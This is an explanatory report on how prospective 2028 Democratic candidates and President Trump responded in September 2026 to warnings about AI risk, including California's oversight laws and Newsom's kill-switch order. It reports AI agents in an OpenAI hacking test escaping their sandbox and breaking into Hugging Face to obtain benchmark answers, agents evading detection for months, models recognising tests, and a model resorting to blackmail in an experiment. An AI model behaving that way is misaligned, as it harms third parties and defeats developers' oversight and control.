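# How Possible Democratic Presidential Candidates Responded to Fears About AI as Trump Dismissed Them, September 2026

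## What led to the AP report, and what did it say?

In September 2026 several prominent Democrats began setting out, almost day by day, how they would protect Americans from artificial intelligence. Political reporters expected most of them to consider running for president in 2028, whether or not they had declared, and so called them potential or possible candidates. President Donald Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. On 18 September the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, published Jill Colvin's account of the contrast, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). The alarm arose from a cyberattack that AI models carried out in July, apparently without their developer's knowledge, and a run of public warnings in early September from people who build such models.

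A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and only a handful of large developers build them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal set by a person, working on computers through many steps with little human direction. It searches, writes and runs programs, and tries again when something fails. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer fails to prevent or stop it. People use the phrase both for an agent that breaks out of a test for a few days, which has happened, and for a possible future in which humanity can no longer correct its AI systems at all. Experts disagree about how likely that future is.

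### The July cyberattack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. Developers run such tests to learn what a model could do if misused. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI reduced the guardrails that normally keep the models from helping with attacks and gave them a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known solutions. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, to look for the solutions.

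The models reached Hugging Face's production database, the live store of data behind its service, as OpenAI admitted on 21 July. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Fortune (2026) used dates that Hugging Face made public to date the attack to 9–13 July, though some other accounts date the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the AI over those days. Most of them failed, but together they gave the AI access.

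According to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over, when Hugging Face wrote about it publicly. At a security conference in Las Vegas in early August, two OpenAI employees traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, during internal tests of an unreleased model, and described agents that had worked together for months before the attack (Fortune, 2026). This is probably part of what AP reporters meant in September when they wrote of hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive humans.

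The episode closely fits the definition of loss of control, since OpenAI wanted a test score and its models broke into another company's systems. It is much weaker evidence of how often the models ordinary customers use would do something similar, because OpenAI had deliberately loosened the limits on the models it was testing.

### The warnings of early September

People at AI companies had voiced worry well before September. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril." In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled Pacing the Frontier. They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*.

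Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, got far more attention when he announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026), also writing for the AP, reported that he left because he was concerned that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose their words carefully for the press told him in private that they had the same fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post at length.

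Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that none of this was new in substance. More unusually, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of keeping AI systems under human control and in line with human values. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable than people. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* has the full statement.

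Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, not based on any measurement, and Coxon's report of what executives say in private rests on his word. But Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, which makes it harder to read his warning as promotion for the company. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also gave reasons that outsiders can partly check. He said that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and that they now recognize when someone is testing them. He also cited the summer's cyber incidents at the leading labs, which connects his resignation to the July attack.

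By the end of the week, lawmakers in Washington were asking for new rules, the Otago Daily Times reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be "capable of taking over the entire internet," with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The AP's Josh Boak summarized the essay two days later in a story that ABC News ran as *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

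Amodei was asking for a slowdown, which is a smaller demand than a pause, meaning a temporary halt to the development of more capable models. Politicians in the following weeks did not always distinguish between the two.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Amodei's main rival, agreed with him that same weekend. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and he asked for the government's help with international coordination. Most accounts also name Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, though there is less on record to show his support. Boak and Colvin both list him among the executives who wanted more government oversight, which is different from asking for slower development, and Colvin does not quote him. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, thought the risks were overblown.

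### Two elections at once

The warnings came during the midterm campaign. On 3 November 2026, less than seven weeks after Colvin's article, Americans would vote for every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governorships. Republicans held both chambers of Congress. The presidential election was two years after the midterms, but the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and Democrats who wanted to succeed him had already begun looking for issues that would raise their profiles.

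For some politicians, the midterms and the 2028 presidential race overlapped. Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, was seeking reelection in a state that Trump had won in 2024. Puel (2026), in *Le progressisme IA a trouvé son discours fondateur*, an article for the French magazine *Le Grand Continent*, also called him a rising figure in the party with 2028 in view. Anything Ossoff said about AI in September would reach Georgia's voters first and Democrats elsewhere soon after. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, was in his last months in office and had no race in November, so the national audience mattered more to him.

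The party was also under some pressure to find a position. Former President Barack Obama had urged Democrats to develop a sharper agenda on the risks of AI, according to *Jon Ossoff calls for inspectors at AI research labs amid industry fears* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Congressional leaders of both parties were discussing "guardrails," or safety rules, but there was little agreement on what the rules should require.

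Advocacy groups were more specific. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" and accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They wanted binding federal safety standards, independent audits of AI models, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress. Action did not look close, and a day earlier *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, had described political inaction in Washington as a challenge.

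### What Colvin reported

Colvin began with two governors. Newsom had signed an executive order that same Friday to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had given a speech on AI risk the day before. Both conceded that states could do only so much without the federal government. She also covered three senators. Ossoff wanted inspectors inside the leading AI labs. Mark Kelly of Arizona was preparing a bill to create a fund, financed by AI companies, for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Ruben Gallego, also of Arizona, had been pressing the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a special committee on AI. Colvin described Ossoff and Kelly as potential contenders for 2028, but did not describe Gallego that way.

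The others in the article had run or were running for Congress. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had championed an AI safety bill and then lost a congressional primary after AI companies spent millions against him. Cait Conley was the Democratic candidate for a closely fought House seat in New York. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, and Mike Rogers, a Republican, were running against each other for the Senate in Michigan.

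Colvin's main claim was that the possible candidates were rushing to show they took the warnings seriously. The evidence for that week is good. Between Sunday 13 September and Friday 18 September, one gave a rally speech on the subject, another gave a policy speech, a third announced a bill and a fourth signed an order. But "rushing" describes the timing better than the substance of what they did. Newsom's order sped up a law that California already had, and Shapiro pointed in his speech to an order he had signed earlier on how his state government uses AI.

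She also reported that a partisan divide was opening, with Democrats growing more alarmed about AI over the last few years and Republicans less so, but she cautioned that "it remains early." She cited polling by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan survey organization. About half of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so. About seven in ten adults expected AI to cause job losses over the next 20 years.

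Pew asked these questions in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and well before Coxon resigned, and they were about daily life and work, not extinction or loss of control. The answers therefore cannot show how each party's voters reacted to the September warnings. Colvin's article also includes a Republican who does not fit the pattern. Rogers called for a slowdown on Monday 14 September, the day Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

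The third claim was that the concern had not reached many local races, partly because candidates feared the kind of spending that Bores had faced. Colvin's example was a rally on 16 September where the crowd cheered Conley's promise to ban data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, but nobody spoke directly about the wider technology or its risks. One rally is slim evidence for a claim about the whole country, and Colvin named the Michigan race as an exception. El-Sayed had told a town hall on 11 September that AI was keeping him up at night, and that "we need to all hit pause." Bores told Colvin that data centers drew so much attention because they were the first place where AI was "meeting democracy," so people put all their worries about AI into that fight.

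### What Ossoff was answering

One part of the article has its events in the wrong order. Colvin wrote that AI executives had called for more oversight, that Trump had responded with posts presenting himself as the only guardrail AI needs, and that "Democrats quickly pounced." Her first example is Ossoff's speech at a rally "last weekend." But Trump wrote those posts on Monday 14 September, as Boak's story for ABC News shows, and Ossoff had spoken in Athens, Georgia, the day before. Ossoff (2026) posted the best-known passage of the speech, which begins "A capable president," on Substack that Sunday at 23:11 UTC (7:11 p.m. in Georgia).

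Most of Ossoff's speech had nothing to do with AI. *Yesterday's rally in Athens* (Ossoff, 2026), the transcript he released afterward, opens with the start of early voting, then one month away, and moves on to prices, the war with Iran and corruption. According to Puel, AI came at the end of the roughly 37-minute speech, in a passage addressed to his two young daughters. Bluestein and colleagues placed his remarks in the context of the researchers' warnings of the previous week and Amodei's call for a slowdown, published a day before the rally. Ossoff's words fit the reading that these prompted him to speak about AI. He wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, and he criticized the president and the speaker of the House for inaction, accusing them of choosing to "sit on their hands and hope for the best."

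Ossoff also said that the president "calls us fools for worrying," so he evidently had an earlier dismissal by Trump in mind, possibly a recent one. Trump was in Ireland that weekend and spoke to reporters at Shannon Airport on Sunday. By Monday morning, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported Trump's attack on Amodei. It is unclear whether Trump made that remark before Ossoff spoke.

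Ossoff, who spoke on the Sunday, and El-Sayed, who spoke on the Friday before, were responding to alarm from within the AI industry and would have had reason to speak even if Trump had posted nothing. Colvin's sequence better fits Shapiro, who spoke three days after the posts, and Newsom, who signed his order a day later.

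## Why did Trump call the warnings a hoax?

Trump's position hardened within about a day. On Sunday 13 September he conceded that the government could put some limits on AI. On Monday afternoon he told an audience of technology executives that "the whole thing is a hoax." He and his allies also gave reasons for not slowing AI down, and some of them are stronger than one would expect from the word "hoax."

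### From "we can put guardrails" to "HOAX"

Trump was at the Irish Open, a golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg, that Sunday when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins," according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an AP story. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters. But he accused "negative forces" of "bringing up things that won't happen." He did not identify these forces or say what rules he would accept.

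On Monday morning, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that AI needs no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." The country, he added, "has that, in spades!" In *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Scribner (2026) counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules. That would put the first on Saturday, so Ossoff could have had it in mind when he spoke in Georgia on Sunday.

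Colvin shortened the post for the AP, reporting that Trump said he himself is the only control or guardrail that AI needs. In the post, Trump described a kind of president and then said that America has one, though he clearly meant himself. More importantly, Colvin's version omits what came next, which Chitwood (2026) included in a longer quotation in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

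Trump made a more serious argument than the boast about his IQ, which is that the government may not need new AI laws if it can already punish companies under the old ones. He did not say which laws he meant. His argument also depends on who is president. His term ends in January 2029, and companies would have no duty to keep up any safeguard that rested only on his judgment.

In a separate post later on Monday, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX," according to ABC News. He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) noted that he also likened them to warnings about climate change. That afternoon he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump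 told the crowd, "The robots will not be taking over."

Calling the warnings a hoax implies that somebody is lying, which goes further than calling them unlikely. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) attributed the word partly to habit, since Trump has used it against investigations and criticism for years. It also reported that he now regards the AI boom as his own achievement and so took the warnings as an attack on his legacy. This is a journalist's reading of Trump's motives, but it fits the posts, in which he also accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

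Trump's posts are hard to reconcile unless he was separating two dangers. If AI companies can do "bad things" that a president has to stop, then AI is dangerous in at least some hands. Perhaps he meant that people can misuse AI but that AI will never act on its own. The July attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for, is evidence against the second claim. But someone could accept everything known about the attack and still find the predictions of extinction far-fetched.

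### Huang's milder view

Huang came close to that position. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science." But he did not accuse Coxon of taking part in a hoax. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and thought companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He also thought developers should slow down or stop for a while "if they feel that their company is out of control."

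Trump would have had trouble agreeing with that last point, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic was saying something similar about the whole industry. But Huang would let each company judge its own work, whereas Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted the government involved. Huang objected that the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

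Huang has a point about the science, since nobody has measured the chance that AI kills everyone, but the lack of measurements doesn't prove that AI is safe. He also has a lot of money at stake. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that Monday as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending on AI.

### The race with China

Trump's most frequent argument was about China. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. Vice President JD Vance, speaking to reporters the same morning, called the competition with China an arms race.

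The argument could hold even if the warnings are true. If Amodei is right that AI will soon be powerful enough to do enormous damage, it matters a great deal which country has the strongest systems. American companies that slowed down alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and the United States would have little say over how carefully those developers worked. Trump suggested on Sunday that winning the race would help deal with the risks.

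Altman had already answered the race argument over the weekend. He accepted that slowing down has drawbacks, but wrote that "pacing will be well worth this cost," and that competition should not let AI's abilities get ahead of efforts to align and monitor it. He had also asked for international coordination, which would mean that other countries slowed down too. An American lead also gives no protection against an accident at an American company, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were American.

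Altman's answer depends on China's cooperation, and it was unclear whether China would cooperate. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, but Stan pointed out that he did not say where Xi had announced it. On Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticized the calls for a slowdown, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. His statement supports Trump's worry that China would not slow down just because American executives had asked, but it hardly supports Trump's claim that China was happy about the warnings. Xi was due to visit Trump later in the month, and AI was likely to come up.

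### What a slowdown would cost

Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in another post on Monday. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, explained that Trump meant AI's role in the economy. Spending on AI had produced a large share of the economic growth of his second term, and the administration was also counting on the technology to raise productivity. On the phone to Huang, Trump called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and complained about states that refuse permits for data centers, which he said make states and people wealthy.

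Trump's position had some support in the stock market. Technology shares slumped on Monday over the prospect of slower spending, before any government had acted, so an actual slowdown might cause much larger losses. Trump went further and wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy."

Amodei warned that the damage from doing nothing could also be vast. Neither man offered a careful estimate, and one day's share prices are weak evidence about the long run. The cost also depends on the rules. A temporary halt to training new models would hurt Nvidia's sales, but outside inspections or a duty to report accidents would cost far less. Trump attacked the people worried about AI as one group, although many of them were asking for these less expensive measures.

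He also treated the fear of an AI takeover and opposition to data centers as the same thing. People who fight a data center in their town come from both parties and are mostly worried about electricity bills, water and farmland, not superintelligence. As an example of the harm they do, Trump said Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because American permits are too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites a week earlier, but Stan noted that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

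### Why would companies ask for regulation?

Trump asked when anyone had ever seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that could ruin them. Vance also found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them," and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse."

The two men were making opposite arguments. If regulation would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI, their leaders had a strong reason to keep quiet, and asking for it anyway suggests that they meant what they said. Vance's argument is better because it explains what the companies might gain. Strict rules could protect the companies that are already ahead, because large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams that a start-up, or a group that gives its models away, may not be able to afford. Economists have long warned that established businesses use regulation in this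 way.

The companies can also profit from fear more directly. At a conference the week before, Huang said of the alarm over AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives an example. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and also offered paid access to 12 organizations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. Access cost $125 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. A company that warns of danger and sells access in the same announcement has mixed motives at best, though Anthropic limited its sales by offering the model to so few customers and provided up to $100 million in usage credits.

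David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's "AI czar" and still had influence at the White House, posed a harder challenge to Altman and Amodei. He argued that if they thought AI was moving too fast, they could control its pace themselves, without a regulatory framework. The challenge is fair, because no American law forces a company to train a stronger model. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to its rivals, and the technology arrives at nearly the same time anyway, whereas a common rule would bind the rivals too. That explains why one company would hesitate to stop, but it is a less convincing reason to do nothing while waiting for Congress.

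### Sacks's claim of an organized campaign

Sacks also attributed the alarm's rapid spread to what he described as a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. After Coxon's post went viral, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop," or psychological operation, connected with the election season and the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

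Part of this is true, since groups that worry about AI do pay to spread their message. 虎嗅网 reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had put $8 million into advertising in key states, including an ad in which a mother talks about her child's suicide. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos, said on 5 September that she had turned down a lobbying firm's offer of a large fee to tell viewers that AI would kill them. She said the firm had already written the script, including the papers she should cite, and would not say who was paying.

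The same article shows how alarm can go beyond the evidence. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, but only after researchers had deliberately removed every acceptable alternative. Under normal conditions, the rate was zero. Headlines and short videos reported only the 96% figure.

But the other side pays for messages too. Build American AI, a group that opposes regulation, offered online creators $5,000 for each optimistic post and had more than $140 million in political money behind it. That sum isn't directly comparable to the $8 million, since one is a whole political fund and the other is a single campaign, but it makes it hard to argue that money explains the fear of AI and not the optimism. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, went further and argued that industry insiders and political groups were themselves promoting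 the story of a bought campaign, and that this story had then persuaded politicians and the White House. Johnston conceded that many groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve skepticism.

Neither the ads nor the offer to Hossenfelder shows that anyone arranged Coxon's resignation. He gave up his equity to leave, and the July letter from AI company employees came well before the final weeks of the campaign. The money is a good reason to be wary of a frightening video, but it does not settle whether companies can control their AI systems, because people can also be paid to repeat something true.

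### What the administration had done by mid-September

"Dismissal" is a fair description of Trump's posts but only partly describes his policy. His administration had consistently resisted binding safety rules, but it had also treated frontier models as a possible threat to national security.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for winning the race with China. Most of the plan was about removing regulations and building data centers faster. But it also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to support research on how to understand and control AI systems, which suggests that the officials behind it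 didn't think the whole subject was a hoax.

The administration was most hostile to state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so these laws remained in force unless a court or Congress acted. But the order put pressure on the states when there was no federal safety law to replace theirs.

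Trump did not issue a fuller AI order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's. Williams (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order* that it set up a process for federal officials to check advanced models for national security dangers before developers release them. The process is voluntary, and it may come too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face happened a month after the order, while OpenAI was still testing one of the models involved and had not released it to anyone.

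Trump also boasted of having stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. He gave no details, and the White House did not immediately answer when Axios asked. In one dispute, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a serious step against an American company, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. That dispute does little to support Trump's claim, because Anthropic wanted the tighter limits.

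The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to Boak. This is better evidence for Trump, since few measures against an AI company are stronger than keeping its product off the market. It also suggests that by a president as guardrail, he meant that the White House would step in against particular companies when it saw fit, without setting rules in advance. Vance left room for more than that on Monday, when he said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, though he did not think Americans "should be scared of anything."

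## What did Governors Newsom and Shapiro do about AI risk?

Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania spoke about AI risk in Pittsburgh on Thursday 17 September, and Gavin Newsom of California signed his executive order the next day. Newsom had more means to act, since most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, the state already had a law on frontier models, and he had signed two more bills on AI oversight earlier that month. Shapiro mainly asked the federal government to act.

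Newsom's order drew attention because it mentioned a kill switch, a mechanism for shutting down an AI model in an emergency. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

### The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one.

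Newsom had a point, because a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. But the attack on Hugging Face, which changed the debate in 2026 more than any other incident, came from a very capable model made by one of the largest developers, the kind of model SB 1047 was written for.

Newsom accepted in the same message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He announced several smaller steps that day, including a law requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on threats from generative AI, which produces text and images (Governor of California, 2024). He also formed a group of academic experts to advise on frontier models.

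In March 2025 the group urged lawmakers to make AI companies disclose risks, have an independent third party evaluate their models, and protect whistleblowers, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). It avoided the more divisive parts of SB 1047, including the kill switch.

### How SB 53 works

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026.

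SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as generally companies with substantial annual revenue. Each developer must write a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. In the plan, the company explains who is responsible for safety, how it identifies and measures major risks, and what it does to reduce them.

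The company writes this plan itself, but the plan must cover the topics in the law. California can penalize a developer that breaks its promises, so a developer that promises little is less likely to be penalized.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, as committee staff of the California Assembly (2025) explained shortly before the bill passed. The public can report incidents too. The law protects employees who reveal significant health and safety risks, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate it, according to the Governor of California (2025). Because AI changes quickly, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year.

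SB 53 contains no shutdown requirement. According to an analysis written for the California Assembly, a 2025 draft required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model, but not to maintain that ability. The draft also required outside auditors to check each year whether companies were following their own safety plans, but lawmakers removed the audits before the final vote.

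California's reporting law, SB 53, was in force when AI models broke into Hugging Face in July, one of the best-known AI incidents so far, but it was unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack caused neither, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it under that category. Another category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified.

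### Two deadlines in the executive order

Newsom gave his reasons in the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months." He also noted that some company leaders were asking for stricter rules. He attributed the lack of federal action to "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders."

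The order itself has three numbered instructions. The first two are deadlines for carrying out laws that Newsom had just signed.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, created a system in which California certifies independent verification organizations to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements, procedures and criteria for certification by 1 May 2027, so the first certified organizations would presumably start work some time later.

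The second deadline, 1 December 2027, is for AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws overlap, but auditors on the registry check whether an AI system complies with state law, while verification organizations look for safety risks, which a system may have even if its developer has broken no law.

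In *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the Governor of California's office promised to "dramatically accelerate" the new oversight. The order gives the new deadlines but not the ones they replace, so it doesn't show how much earlier they are. The first deadline is more than seven months after Newsom signed the order, and the second is more than 14 months after. That may be quick for a state agency that has to build a certification system from nothing, but it is slow compared with the 6 to 12 months in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared a far worse attack than the one in July.

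Both deadlines also fall after Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could change or withdraw the order, but he would need the Legislature to repeal the two laws.

### Four questions about stronger rules

In the third instruction, Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to advise him on changes to state law. The agency had to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to consider at least four ideas:

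- requiring large frontier developers to have verification organizations working inside their labs, where they would carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with a verification organization checking on an ongoing basis that it works;
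- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as those that companies had recently reported.

Newsom's order asked for advice on a kill switch but did not mandate one, so the AP's summary needs correcting. The order did not require any company to build anything. It told the agency to study the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of each idea, and the agency could conclude that a kill switch would not work. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) correctly reported that the order "does not require a shutoff yet."

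Newsom's office made the confusion more likely. The headline of its press release announced an order to "advance the creation of an AI kill switch," but that part of the order only requests a report. The release also misdescribed another proposal. It said California was considering whether independent third parties should write the companies' safety plans, but in the order, the companies still write the plans and outsiders check them. The difference is important because an organization that wrote a safety plan would be a poor choice to judge it.

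California had considered two of the four ideas before and left them out of SB 53. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called the order a "change of tune" on parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the kill switch. She attributed the change to growing public alarm over what AI might do.

Newsom was also a likely presidential candidate and clearly stood to benefit politically from changing his mind, but he had better reasons to reconsider a shutdown requirement than when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. At that time, an AI model escaping its developer's control was mostly a prediction. By September 2026, Kuang reported, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations' computers.

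Newsom could not have enacted a new law that week because the Legislature had finished its regular session at the end of August. New laws would have to wait unless he called a special session, a meeting of lawmakers on subjects the governor chooses. He floated the idea in an interview with Politico on 17 September. The work due by the November deadline would have given such a session a starting point.

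### What the experts recommended

Newsom named four advisers on his AI executive order on 23 September, which left them less than eight weeks for the work. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal systems for AI; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford, who studies the governance of new technology. Goldman, Nelson and Reich had worked for the federal government under Democratic presidents.

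The panel had much more expertise in governance than in engineering, a weakness when one of the questions is whether a kill switch is technically feasible. Newsom's office promised that the group would talk to leading technical researchers. Goldman called "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

The agency's report came out on 18 November, two days after the deadline, and went further than Newsom's four questions. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment.

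This would change the basic design of SB 53, which lets companies choose their own standards. Newsom accused Trump that day of leaving AI regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." SB 53 had some of the same weakness, and the report was partly an admission of that. State-set rules were not a new idea in California. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office had reviewed a proposed measure to create a California AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

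Under the report's proposal, the deadline for reporting most safety incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours. The limit for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A shorter deadline helps only if the company knows about the incident. OpenAI reportedly learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face wrote about it, so a 48-hour limit would not have stopped that attack, though it might have involved the state sooner afterward.

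The panel also had to address the problem that companies pay their own auditors. At a State Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Khari Johnson's CalMatters report, which Lost Coast Outpost ran as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), lists two remedies. California would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost their independence or lacked technical skill. The panel recommended only that the state consider the second remedy, which is to assign auditors to companies so that a lab could not choose a lenient one. The second is probably more effective, because it removes the reason for the pressure.

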